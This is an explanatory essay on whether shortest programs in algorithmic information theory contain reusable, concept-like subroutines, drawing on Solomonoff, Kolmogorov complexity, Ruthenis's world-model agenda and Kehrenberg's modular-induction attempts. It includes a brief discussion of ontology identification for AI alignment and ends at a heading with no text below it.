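# Do the shortest programs contain reusable parts that act as concepts?

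## Shortest programs, subroutines and what would count as a concept

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff was interested in prediction. A learner that gives more credence to shorter programs will, in a precise sense, come to predict any pattern a computer can generate.

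Programmers build programs from named parts, reuse many of them, and usually intend each to represent something, such as a date, a customer or a triangle. The shortest program for a body of data is selected only for its length, and no programmer designs its parts. People who work on the theory of concepts disagree about whether it would also contain reusable parts that represent things.

### Program length

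A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so we measure length using a fixed universal computer, or programming language, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop.

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the example of a 64-digit binary string, 0101...01, which has the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". The matching program is a loop with a repeat count. If the count rises from 32 to a million, the string grows to two million digits, but the program grows by only about twenty bits.

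Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a counting argument showing that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The shortest program for a typical string is essentially "print the following" with the string attached, so it has no interesting parts to look for. But a string can look random and still have a short program, as with the digits of π, which a short program can print indefinitely.

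The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it gets y as a free input. Take a string r of a thousand coin flips and the same string reversed. Each has a complexity of about a thousand bits, but given r, a tiny program prints the reversed string. The mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately:

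I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

For r and its reversal this comes to about a thousand bits, which is nearly everything there is to know about either of them.

The chain rule connects these quantities:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to logarithmic terms

Half of the rule is easy to prove. A program for x, followed by a program that turns x into y, is a program for the pair, so the left side cannot be much larger than the right. The other half, that no joint program is much shorter, has a difficult proof, which Grünwald and Vitányi credit to Péter Gács. The difference between the two sides is at most logarithmic, which for objects of a million bits means a small multiple of twenty bits. It shrinks to a constant if the second program gets the shortest program for x instead of x itself. Describing things one at a time therefore adds almost no length, provided that later stages can draw on earlier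 ones. But the rule works equally well with x and y swapped, so it gives no reason to treat either one as more basic.

### The choice of machine

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two machines but not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler. Suppose p is the shortest Java program that prints x. Attaching p to a LISP program that translates and runs Java gives a LISP program that prints x and is longer than p only by the length of the translator. The same construction works from LISP to Java.

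The constant matters because, for one particular string fixed in advance, the gap between two machines can be "literally anything" (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). For example, any universal machine can be altered so that a program starting with 1 prints *War and Peace*, while a program starting with 0 runs as before on the remaining bits. The new machine is still universal, and the shortest program for any other text is at most one bit longer than it was. But the novel now has a one-bit program, which has no parts.

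In a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov supposed that complexity estimates from different reasonable machines would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which is close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. But the invariance theorem only bounds the difference in program length and doesn't constrain how the programs work. A useful subroutine may take fewer than a few hundred bits, so the shortest programs on two reasonable machines could be about the same length even if only one of them contains that subroutine.

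### Why nobody can certify a shortest program

No program computes K(x) for every x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, another program could use it to take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one with complexity at least m. This searching program needs a fixed number of bits, c, plus about 2 log m bits to write down m. It would therefore print a string of complexity at least m while being only about 2 log m + c bits long, which is impossible for large m.

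One can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and noting whenever a shorter one prints x. The estimate falls until it reaches the true value, but in general nobody can tell when it has. A shorter program may still be running, and, as *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, there is no general method for deciding whether a running program will ever stop (the halting problem). Grünwald and Vitányi describe the situation with a phrase from Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know". Proofs don't solve the problem either, because any given sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many strings incompressible.

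This limit applies in general, but for a very small string on a very simple machine, a person may be able to check each shorter program and show that it prints something else or runs forever. In other cases, claims about shortest programs must be based on theorems about all shortest programs or on the shortest programs found so far, which may not be the shortest possible.

### Solomonoff's prior

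Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight. If fair coin flips supply the reference machine's input, the chance that they spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), so a given 20-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a given 30-bit program. The prior probability of x is the total chance that the flips spell out a program whose output begins with x.

The shortest programs count heavily toward that total. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* stresses that a hypothesis can also gain weight from having a great many programs, as might happen when a physical theory can use many different coordinate systems.

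The learner that uses this prior is an idealisation that no computer could run. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how it works. The learner starts with every program, weighted by length, discards those whose output contradicts an observation, and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The loss on each prediction can be defined as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what then happened. Over any stretch of data, the total loss of a learner that mixes hypotheses in this way is at most n bits more than that of a hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−n).

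Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains this convergence guarantee. The guarantee comes from dominance, which roughly means that the mixture gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in its class. Other positive weights that don't favor short programs would also yield convergence, with different constants. If Sterkenburg is right, the learner's predictive record is not much evidence that short programs divide the world in a sensible way.

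### Two-part codes

A two-part code splits a description into a model, which holds the regularities, and the data given that model. For the string of 32 repetitions, the model could be a machine that prints "01" as many times as its input specifies, and the data would be the number 32. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi treats a similar string this way and counts the number of repetitions as accidental, assuming that the observer stopped recording at a random moment. For a table of planetary observations, the model would contain the law of gravity and the settings of the observations, and the data part would contain the measurement errors.

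Up to a constant, K(x) is the length of the shortest two-part code for x, but many different splits between model and data reach that length. At one extreme, the model is the universal machine and the entire shortest program counts as data. At the other, the model is a machine that can print only x, and there is no data left. To pick one split, Vitányi admits only models that halt on every input, which excludes the universal machine, and then chooses the shortest of the remaining models that achieve the minimum total length.

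This is the closest thing in the classical theory to a distinction between what is meaningful in a string and what is not. It separates regularity from noise, but not one regularity from another. The model of the planets is a single block, and the definition does not require it to contain one part for gravity and another for Jupiter.

### Reuse, modularity and being concept-like

A subroutine is a piece of a program that is defined once and that other pieces can call. People who say that short programs should have "parts" may mean any of three properties, which are easy to confuse.

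A program reuses a subroutine by calling it from two or more places. This saves bits when the subroutine is long and a call to it is short.

A module is a part of a program that interacts with the rest only through a small interface, so someone can understand or change it separately from the rest.

A concept-like part represents something that recurs in the data, helps with new tasks, and would also appear in other learners. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026), a survey of models that treat concepts as programs, cites experiments in which three-year-olds learned the meaning of a new word from one example. That is hard to explain unless the child already has something for the word to attach to. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) draw the same conclusion from babies, and argue that the ease with which people learn each other's words is evidence that different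 minds form much the same concepts. They also stress that prediction doesn't guarantee this, because two learners can agree on every prediction while using quite different latent variables, which are quantities that aren't in the data but that a learner posits to explain how the observed quantities are related.

A program can reuse code without being modular. For example, a program might draw a fence and then a staircase, calling the same routine for both. The routine adds one to memory cell 7 and draws a line as long as the number now in that cell. The fence code also uses cell 7 to count its posts, and the staircase code uses it for the height of the next step. The routine is reused, but it isn't modular, because what it draws depends on what its callers have left in cell 7, and changing it also disrupts the post count.

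A part can also be both reused and modular without being a concept. A program on a typical reference machine has to read numbers from its own bits and detect where each one ends. One standard code, which Grünwald and Vitányi describe, gives the number's length as a run of ones, followed by a zero and then the number itself. A long program might call a routine for decoding such numbers from hundreds of places. The routine would have a simple interface, taking in bits and returning a number, and it would also help with new tasks on the same machine. Yet it represents nothing in the data, and it would be useless to a learner whose machine marks the ends of numbers differently.

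Some parts pass all three tests. In one of Parab's examples, a function that computes *mx + b* calls one helper for multiplication and another for addition. The addition helper has many callers, works the same way for all of them, and corresponds to something most learners who deal with quantities would need. It is harder to say whether brevity alone favours parts like this one over parts like the number decoder, or clean parts over the routine with cell 7.

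### Finding diamond in a world model

The answer matters in practice for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Soares and the article *Ontology identification* both use diamond as an example because it seems to have a crisp definition. It consists of carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose an idealised learner of Solomonoff's kind watches the world through a webcam until its predictions are excellent, and someone then wants to know how much diamond there is.

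The learner's best program outputs a forecast of the bits from the camera, but its internal workings are harder to interpret. If the program happened to represent each atom as a token with a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, one could look for diamond by searching for tokens of type 6 (carbon) with four other 6s in their lists. However, no general rule locates the representation of carbon in an arbitrary program that predicts well, or guarantees that there is one. *Ontology identification* describes an extreme case: a program might predict the camera's bits by simulating another universe in which a very intelligent civilisation evolves and works out the next bit. Any information about diamond in that program would be somewhere in the thoughts of the simulated inhabitants.

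Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some internal structure that roughly corresponds to atoms. The correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases, particularly if the model uses quantum mechanics and the definition of diamond does not. *Ontology identification* raises the hope that if the learner is restricted to a richer language of objects, causes and categories, the simplest good hypothesis will already include diamond as a category. This hope depends on what short programs look like in a well-chosen language.

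### Three views

One view is that brevity alone produces concept-like parts, because the shortest description states each recurring pattern only once. *Research Agenda*, a plan for building world models that people can read, relies on this view. A rival view is that the shortest program can be one entangled whole in which each bit serves several purposes, because program length doesn't measure how cleanly the parts are separated. A third view is that concepts require something beyond brevity. In his theory of condensation, for example, Sam Eisenstat requires that a learner be able to answer any set of questions by retrieving few bits.

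Their disagreement comes down to a handful of points:

- whether the information that two things share can always go into a part of its own;
- whether simple laws at the lowest level make descriptions of higher levels useless for brevity, as a commenter on *Synthesizing standalone world models part 4* objected;
- whether the shortest programs that people have actually found are modular or tangled;
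- whether the subroutines that learners acquire by compressing many programs at once are concept-like or merely convenient;
- whether a single fixed task is enough to produce such parts, or whether the tasks have to change.

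## The view that short programs factor out whatever repeats

A program usually gets shorter when a programmer replaces repeated lines with calls to a subroutine, so some people expect the shortest programs to contain reusable parts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a block of b bits occurs k times in a program. Writing it out every time takes kb bits. Making it a subroutine takes b bits for the block, d bits to set up the definition, and c bits for each call. The subroutine saves space when

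b + d + kc < kb

Suppose defining a subroutine takes d = 10 bits on top of the block itself, and each call takes c = 8 bits. A 20-bit block used twice takes 40 bits written out and 46 bits as a subroutine, so it isn't worth defining. With three uses the totals are 60 and 54, so the subroutine is shorter. Longer blocks need fewer uses, and any block over 26 bits is worth defining if it is used twice. An 11-bit block needs eight uses and a 9-bit block needs twenty. Defining a block of 8 bits or fewer never shortens the program, because the call is at least as long as the block.

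The number of bits needed to call a subroutine depends on how often the program uses it. As Solomonoff explained in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), a symbol that turns up with probability p can have a code of about −log₂ p bits. A routine that accounts for a quarter of all the symbols in a program then takes two bits to call, while one that accounts for a single symbol in 4,096 takes twelve. Even short blocks are therefore worth naming if they are common enough. But probabilities have to sum to one, so every new name takes some probability from the others and lengthens their codes, which discourages libraries full of rarely used parts.

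Exact repeats are uncommon in most data, but a subroutine that takes inputs can also capture what similar things have in common. Solomonoff works through an intelligence-test puzzle in which three pictures each show a shape followed by the same shape upside down. One candidate for the fourth picture follows this pattern with a new shape, and the other shows a shape followed by an unchanged copy. A program that describes the three pictures and the first candidate needs one operation ("print the shape, then invert it and print it to the right") and four shapes. With the second candidate, it needs another operation as well. Solomonoff supposes that the shortest descriptions of the two sets take 100 and 105 bits, adds the weights of a few slightly longer descriptions, and finds the first candidate about thirty times as probable as the second.

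The pictures in that puzzle share a relation between shapes, though no single shape appears in all of them. The shortest description includes this relation only once. The relation also helps with new pictures, so it is a good example of a concept-like part that comes from keeping the description short.

### No long repetition survives

The break-even rule compares two ways of writing a program. A more general argument shows that a shortest program on any reference machine cannot contain a long repetition.

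Let p be a shortest program for x, with a length of n bits, and suppose that another program q prints p. We can make a program for x by putting a fixed instruction before q that means "run what follows, then run whatever it prints". If the instruction takes e bits, the new program is e bits longer than q. No program for x has fewer than n bits, so q must have at least n − e bits. A shortest program therefore cannot be compressed by more than e bits, where e depends only on the machine.

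Suppose p contains the same block of b bits in two places. We could describe p by leaving out the second copy and giving three numbers: where the first copy starts, where the second one goes, and how long the block is. In a million-bit program, each number takes at most 20 bits, so about 60 bits, plus a few to mark where each number ends, would replace the b bits of the second copy. If b is much larger than this, the description is shorter than n − e, which is impossible.

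The view is right that a shortest program doesn't repeat itself at length. Similar reasoning rules out any other regularity that a short program could exploit, such as a large surplus of ones over zeros. Short repetitions can survive, however. In a million coin flips, some 35-bit block will almost certainly occur twice by chance, and pointing back to the first copy would take more bits than writing the block again.

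### Removing repetition without making a part

It doesn't follow that the program has subroutines, because there are other ways to get rid of a repetition. Suppose the machine also has a 12-bit instruction that means "copy the 20 bits that began so many places back". The first occurrence of the block then takes 20 bits and each later one takes 12, with no definition to set up. For the 20-bit block from the earlier example, the totals in bits are:

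| Uses | Written out | Subroutine | Copy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 46 | 32 |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | 44 |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | 68 |
| 6 | 120 | 78 | 80 |

Copying is the shortest option for up to five uses of the block, and the subroutine is shortest from six onward. A program that uses copy instructions contains no long repetition, as the theorem requires, but it also has no named part for the block. If the machine expands the program before running it, the expanded version contains the full block everywhere it is used.

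Subroutines take fewer bits than copy instructions for patterns that recur often, particularly in a long program, where a copy instruction needs more bits to specify how far back the pattern is. On a machine like this one, we should expect the shortest programs to use named subroutines for the most common patterns and unnamed copies for the occasional ones.

Probabilities are another way to remove redundancy. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine is given strings such as "35, 41, +" followed by 76, and searches for a short program to replace each answer. Programs are written with seven symbols, three for the items in the input and four for the arithmetic operations. If all seven are equally likely, the program "first item, second item, add" has a probability of 1 in 343, or 8.4 bits. Writing out 76 as a 16-bit number takes nearly twice as many bits.

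After many examples, the machine can use the fact that these programs almost always start with the first item, followed by the second. The last symbol is also predictable because it matches the sign in the input. The whole program then takes almost no bits to encode. The machine now uses the rule "apply the sign to the two numbers", but the rule exists only as a set of adjusted probabilities, not in a subroutine.

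Solomonoff thought that the main ways to compress most data were assigning probabilities to symbols and defining new symbols. Only defining new symbols creates a reusable part.

### Solved problems as a source of definitions

Solomonoff was interested in reusable parts before he invented algorithmic probability. According to his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he described a machine in 1956 that sorted events into categories. It derived new categories from those that had been useful, tested them in prediction, and combined the successful ones with older ones to make more. In 1967 he suggested that a computer might do induction by naming subsequences of symbols.

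The design in the 1986 paper alternates between solving problems and compressing the solutions. The machine searches for a solution with Leonid Levin's procedure, which gives each candidate running time in proportion to its probability. If no candidate works, it doubles the total time and starts again. If a solution has probability p and takes time t to generate and test, the search finds it in less than 2t/p.

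The machine then spends about as long on compression as it spent on the problem. It searches for a single code that covers both its existing knowledge and the new solution, and is shorter than their separate codes combined. One way to shorten the code is to give a short name to a sequence of operations that several solutions share. Any later solution that uses the sequence then has a higher probability, so the next search reaches it sooner.

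Reusing earlier definitions can greatly shorten the search. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff considers a solution that has a probability of 10^(−16) and takes a microsecond to test. The search would take about 10^10 seconds, or more than three hundred years. If earlier definitions halve the length of the solution's code, its probability rises to 10^(−8) and the search takes 100 seconds.

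This makes definitions useful beyond the bits they save in describing old data. It's the best argument for expecting compressed parts to help with new tasks, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones. Solomonoff also expected people to find compressed knowledge easier to understand, because it replaces a mass of data with a few laws. He added that higher laws are easier to find from lower ones than from raw data. For example, Newton's laws were easier to find from Kepler's than they would have been from tables of planetary positions.

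However, not all compression helps in this way. Solomonoff reported that a good text compressor shrank a 71-kilobyte file of LISP code by a factor of 6.33. Much of the reduction came from abbreviating programmers' long function names, which does not help a machine find solutions. He guessed that the file would still shrink by a factor of two or three without the long names. The compressor predicts each symbol from the few before it, and he thought it would need much modification before it could properly recognise useful subfunctions.

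The machine's parts also depend on its training, not only on brevity. Solomonoff wanted a trainer to design the sequence of problems. In one of his methods, the trainer takes a hard problem with a known solution, breaks the solution into simpler functions, and keeps breaking those down until only the basic operations of the language are left. The trainer then invents a problem for each function and presents the problems starting with the simplest. If the machine ends up with a sensible set of functions, this is partly because the trainer had already divided the subject that way.

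By 1986 Solomonoff had programmed very little of the system. Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, built a version that uses the programming language Scheme as its reference machine, and found that incremental learning was effective on two training sequences. After each problem, the system adjusts its probabilities, stores solutions for reuse, learns programming idioms and looks for frequent subprograms. Because the system was designed to look for frequent subprograms, we can't tell from the experiment whether a plain search for short programs would have produced them.

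### Parts that pay only when fragments are joined

Solomonoff's joint code can contain a definition that neither separate code contains. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) based a formal definition on this in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*. Suppose two program fragments each contain the same 30-bit block once. Using the bit counts from the break-even example, a subroutine used once would take 48 bits instead of 30, so the shortest library for either fragment alone leaves it out. When the fragments are joined, the subroutine takes 56 bits and writing the block out twice takes 60, so the shortest library for the whole includes it.

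In the general version, a model takes the place of the library. For any data x, let m_x be the model in the shortest two-part code for x. If several models give equally short codes, m_x is the simplest of them. The amount of new compositional structure that appears when x_a and x_b combine to form x is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_xa, m_xb)

This is the number of bits needed to specify the best model of the whole, given the best models of the two fragments. It is close to zero if the second fragment only contains more uses of the first one's library. It is also close to zero if the fragments are unrelated, because then the joint library is just the two libraries side by side. It is larger if joining the fragments makes a new function worthwhile or leads to a reorganisation. For example, one fragment might justify a routine for multiplying matrices and the other a routine for computing the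 length of a vector, and the shortest joint library might define the second routine in terms of the first.

The measure is stricter than mutual information. Two fragments with the same library have high mutual information, because a joint description has to include the library only once, but they score zero on this measure.

Elmoznino and colleagues use pictures of cats to explain how larger concepts could emerge as data accumulate. A single picture contains enough edges and textures to make them worth defining. A reusable definition of a cat shortens the program only over many pictures, and definitions of breeds require even more. This is the break-even rule on a larger scale, with k growing as the learner sees more.

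They also evolved strings to score highly on this definition. Each string had 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and its model was a grammar, a list of named replacement rules such as A → 01 and B → AA. The fitting procedure added a rule only if the estimated saving in description length was greater than the length needed to describe the rule. In one set of runs, strings scored well if new rules became worthwhile at every scale, from joins between four-symbol pieces up to the join between the two halves. In the other set, strings were selected only for having a large grammar.

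The first set produced more deeply nested grammars, but with fewer and shorter rules. The second produced long rules with little hierarchy. So whether the parts build on one another depends on the data, and the shortest description of a string with a lot of structure may still consist of largely unrelated parts.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether brevity creates parts in the first place, because a grammar is made of named rules by design. The general definition allows any kind of model. It counts the new bits in the model of the whole, but those bits could be spread throughout the model instead of forming a separable part.

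The definition also assumes that there is only one best model, which isn't always true. Let P, Q and R be unrelated 20-bit blocks, and suppose a program contains the sequences PQ, PQR and QR. Written out, they take 140 bits. With d = 10 and c = 8, a subroutine for PQ saves 14 bits, and so does a subroutine for QR. Using both doesn't help, because they overlap in PQR, and a subroutine for Q alone saves only 6 bits. The program therefore has two equally short descriptions, with different parts.

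Suppose the first fragment consists of PQ and PQR, and the second is QR. The first fragment's library already contains PQ. If the library for the whole also contains PQ, the score is about zero, but if it contains QR instead, the score is about 20 bits. A program with a hundred independent triples like this would have 2^100 equally short libraries, with scores from about zero to about 2,000 bits. The rule of choosing the simplest model doesn't narrow them down, since they are all equally simple.

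Exact ties like this may be rare in real data, and Elmoznino and colleagues treat their formulas as idealisations that ignore small differences in length. But if two learners could find equally short programs with different parts, a part's presence in a shortest program doesn't guarantee that other learners would find it too.

### From compression to a world model

Thane Ruthenis draws a more ambitious conclusion in *Research Agenda* (2025). The argument starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once but still understand organisms, economies and large computer programs, by dividing them into parts and understanding each part in terms of simpler ones. Ruthenis infers that the world must have a structure that lets our knowledge break down into steps that are each simple given the earlier ones.

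The next step is to build a hierarchy in which every shared fact appears once. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, also by Ruthenis, describes a procedure that creates a new variable for each group of variables, holding the information that all members of the group share. If a larger group also shares some of that information, the procedure leaves that part in the larger group's variable and removes it from the smaller group's. It then deletes any new variable left empty.

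In a toy shop, this would give one variable for what all the products have in common, another for what the toys have in common beyond that, and one each for toy cars and construction toys. A Lego car would come under both the last two. The details of each product would be at the bottom.

Nothing in this hierarchy appears twice, so Ruthenis concludes that it is also the shortest lossless description of the data. A powerful enough compressor, working on a large and varied body of natural data, should therefore produce something equivalent. Ruthenis's example is the Pile, a large collection of text. To fit the Pile into as little disk space as possible, a compressor would have to discover and exploit the abstract regularities in what the text describes.

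This reasoning counts the information in the variables but leaves out the bits needed to define and call them. With the bit counts used above, a 12-bit fact that three products share takes 36 bits if the program repeats it and 46 if the program defines it once, so the shortest description of a small shop would repeat it. This overhead matters much less for something the size of the Pile, where any fact general enough to be interesting probably recurs thousands of times. The procedure also assumes that one can compute the shared information from the variables and move it into its own variable. Ruthenis mentions a case, based on the exclusive-or of two bits, where the procedure does not produce the shortest description.

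Even if the procedure works perfectly, the pieces it produces are not quite concepts. The piece just below "product" contains only what one has to add to "product" to get "toy". Ruthenis calls such pieces "correction terms" and says they may have no clear meaning on their own. To recover the concept of a toy, a reader has to combine the piece with everything above it. That is easy in a tidy hierarchy, but removing all the redundancy from a description still makes its individual pieces harder to interpret.

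A commenter on *Research Agenda* raised a different objection, based on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg that more powerful computable predictors must also be more complex. The commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and readable. Ruthenis replied that a high Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make something a "monolithic, irreducibly complex mess". Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still use it by looking up one article at a time. This answers the objection well, because the theorem concerns only length, which doesn't determine structure. But that is also a problem for Ruthenis's own argument about programming languages.

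### Measuring length in a readable language

A neat hierarchy is of little use if nobody can read its language. Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. If Python is badly suited to describing the universe, the shortest program will begin by defining a better notation and then use that for everything else. The notation may be completely alien, but its definition has to start from Python.

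Ruthenis argues that the shortest definition would be a chain of steps, each simple given the ones before it. A reader could choose any term, trace its definition back to ordinary Python, and then work forward again. This would be about as hard as learning new physics from a textbook while also making sense of a huge program, but much easier than discovering the physics. Ruthenis also argues that a neural network could not serve as the definition, because the program would have to list all of its parameters.

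The last claim isn't true in general, because a program can include the instructions for training a network instead of the trained network. Such a program starts with an untrained network, uses its predictions to decode the first stretch of data, trains it on that stretch, and repeats the process for each later stretch. The program never contains the trained parameters, but it needs extra bits to correct the network's poor early predictions. Elmoznino and colleagues used this principle to estimate the information in their image models, adding up the excess prediction error during training. Such a program might still be longer than a well-organised hierarchy, but counting the network's parameters doesn't show that it is.

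The invariance theorem raises a broader difficulty. Ruthenis argues that a readable language would add only a fixed amount to a program's length, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. But the shortest program in an obscure language also becomes a valid Python program if it is preceded by an interpreter for that language written in Python, and a Python programmer could read only the interpreter.

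An interpreter for a simple machine might take several thousand bits. If a full description of the world takes several billion, requiring it to be in Python constrains about a millionth of it. Solomonoff regarded this small effect as an advantage, because it means that a learner with enough data will make nearly the same predictions whichever machine is chosen. It's a problem for Ruthenis, because a choice that affects length so little can't do much to make the rest of the program readable.

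Ruthenis could answer that the shortest program would have an orderly hierarchy in any reasonable language because the universe has one. The argument about notation does depend on this assumption about the universe. But then the program would be readable because of the universe's hierarchy, and measuring length in Python would add little beyond a place to start reading.

Ruthenis also expects some "annoying messiness" from code-golfing, which means writing programs in as few characters as possible, however hard they are to follow. The problem would probably be severe, because a shortest program hardly compresses at all, while ordinary source code compresses well, as Solomonoff's LISP file did. A long program of minimal length therefore can't look like ordinary Python. It would look more like a short unpacking command followed by a very long string of apparently random characters.

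The unpacked code might still be well organised, with subroutines that a patient reader could work out. But it would have no descriptive names or comments, and it would use any trick that saved even one bit, including tricks that made unrelated routines depend on each other. Ruthenis hopes to deal with this through practical adjustments and regularisation, which means the search would penalise things like obscure code. The program that scores best under such penalties may no longer be the shortest.

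## The view that the shortest program can be one tangled whole

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kehrenberg describes three attempts to define a search that would compress a whole world into parts a person could recognise. Kehrenberg calls this problem "modular induction". Only the most restricted attempt might work. The way the other two fail is a good argument that a preference for short descriptions doesn't by itself divide a program into parts.

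Kehrenberg made the task as easy as possible. The world never changes, and the learner sees every atom directly and only has to sort concrete objects into categories. All three attempts rely on the idea that a category such as "oak tree" saves space.

### A library of exact patterns

The simplest attempt uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Some patterns, called still lifes, never change. One is the beehive, a ring of six live cells, which also has a version with a tail.

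Kehrenberg describes a grid of still lifes with a file that lists prototypes. Each prototype gives its width, height and live cells, and can also point to smaller prototypes. For example, the prototype for a beehive with a tail can point to the plain beehive and add the tail's cells. The topmost prototype is the whole grid. The search goes through every file in this format that reproduces the grid and picks the smallest.

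Suppose the grid has a thousand cells on each side, so a position takes about 20 bits. Listing the six cells of a beehive separately takes 120 bits. If a beehive prototype takes 30 bits to define and 5 bits to select, each copy takes 25 bits, including its position. Ten beehives then take 280 bits, including the definition, instead of 1,200.

Kehrenberg thinks this might find roughly the right objects, but only if they repeat exactly. The tail can attach in four ways, and each needs its own prototype. The format also can't express a category like "spaceship", which covers any pattern that moves and then returns to its original shape. It would miss oak trees too, because no two oaks match atom by atom.

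Even this limited success depends on the file format. A file can contain only patterns, positions and pointers, so every compression consists of separate parts, and looking for the shortest file only determines which parts it has. The same is true of the grammars that Elmoznino and colleagues evolved.

### One prototype for everything

To handle oak trees, Kehrenberg needed a looser measure of likeness, and chose conditional complexity. If P is a prototype and I₁ is an instance of it, K(I₁|P) is small when a short program can turn P into I₁. The prototype would hold the general blueprint of an oak, and each tree would need only enough extra bits to fill in its own details. A concept with several instances then costs

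K(P) + K(I₁|P) + K(I₂|P) + ...

plus a few bits per instance for things like its position. The search picks the set of concepts that reproduces the world at the lowest total cost.

The solution with the shortest total description is useless. It has one prototype, the entire world, and one instance, also the entire world. Describing the prototype takes K(world) bits, and describing the instance takes almost none, because a program only has to copy the prototype.

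No other solution can do noticeably better, because of the inequality

K(P, I₁, I₂, ...) ≤ K(P) + K(I₁|P) + K(I₂|P) + ...

which holds up to a small overhead. This is the easy half of the chain rule, extended to several instances: running the separate programs one after another is already a way to print everything. The shortest joint program may be shorter still, because it can share code between instances in ways that separate programs can't. Splitting a program therefore never makes it shorter, apart from that overhead.

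Kehrenberg tried many ways to repair the scheme, and none worked. The measure of likeness is also flawed. A textbook that describes the cells and chemistry of apples contains most of what a program needs to produce an apple, so the measure puts a prototype apple "close" to the textbook as well as to other apples.

### What a split costs

The inequality doesn't tell us how much longer a split description is. The chain rule does. Suppose the world W consists of the instances I₁ to Iₖ and nothing else. Up to logarithmic terms, the split description is longer than K(W) by

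[K(I₁|P) + ... + K(Iₖ|P) − K(W|P)] + K(P|W)

The part in brackets is the information the instances share with one another beyond what P explains. The last term is the information in P that one can't recover from the instances.

Suppose a world contains a hundred oak leaves that share a 10,000-bit blueprint, and each leaf has 500 bits of detail unrelated to any other leaf's. If the blueprint can be worked out from the leaves, both terms are close to zero. The split description and the shortest program then each take about 60,000 bits, so dividing the world into a concept and its instances adds almost no length.

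Suppose the leaves come from ten trees, with ten leaves each, and the leaves of each tree share 200 of their 500 bits. The shortest program states these shared bits once per tree and takes 10,000 + 10 × 200 + 100 × 300 = 42,000 bits. The split description with a single oak-leaf prototype still takes 60,000. Adding a prototype for each tree, defined in terms of the general one, reduces this to 42,000 as well. Kehrenberg's scheme didn't allow prototypes to build on one another, which the essay lists as one of the scheme's basic problems.

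The last term matters if the prototype contains unnecessary information. If the world has only leaves, a prototype that contains 3,000 bits about acorns makes the description 3,000 bits longer.

A modular description is about as short as any other if the instances are independent given the prototype and the prototype can be recovered from them. But the shortest program may still not be modular. Marking where each leaf begins and ends might take ten bits per leaf, or a thousand bits in total, and a program that blurs the boundaries might save some of those bits. Such small savings determine which program is shortest, and they have little to do with whether anyone could understand it.

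### Smuggling in an interpreter

Kehrenberg's third attempt replaces prototypes with generating functions. A generating function for oak leaves prints an average oak leaf with no input, and needs longer inputs to print more unusual ones. All instances of a concept must now come from the same function. This helps with the apple problem, because a function that prints both apples and textbooks must include paper and ink, so it is longer than a function for apples alone.

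Kehrenberg limits the length of each function so that no single one can describe everything. A function can call any function below it in a hierarchy, and its length doesn't include the functions it calls. The functions can therefore still describe complicated things, but only in small steps. Kehrenberg compares this to how people understand an aeroplane. Nobody can think about the airflow over the whole machine at once, but people can follow an explanation in terms of lift and control surfaces. Kehrenberg doesn't say how to choose the limit.

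The total length is the length of all the functions plus the length of the input that makes the top function print the world. That input can be any length, which creates a loophole. One of the functions can be an interpreter for a programming language, which runs its input as a program. The input can then be the shortest program for the entire world, however tangled that program is.

As with Ruthenis's Python programs, the interpreter adds only a fixed number of bits, u, however large the world is. Every solution has to describe the world completely, so none can be much shorter than K(W). A modular solution can therefore be shorter than this one only if its total overhead stays below about u bits, which is difficult in a world with millions of objects if each call wastes even a fraction of a bit.

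Limiting the inputs as well would close the loophole, but Kehrenberg rejects this because the world may contain complicated lumps whose pieces all interact strongly. Such a lump has no simpler parts, so a program can include it only as a long input. The alternative is to ban interpreters. A low enough limit on function size keeps any single function from containing an interpreter, but several small functions that call each other could still together form one. Requiring every function to output an arrangement of atoms would make this harder, but it would also exclude useful general tools, such as a function that rotates things.

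Kehrenberg concluded that it was probably time for a different approach, perhaps one that throws away uninteresting detail instead of compressing the whole world. The essay shows that limiting the size of the parts doesn't help much if the search can move the complexity somewhere else, though it doesn't prove that every compression scheme fails.

### Five days of weather in eight bits

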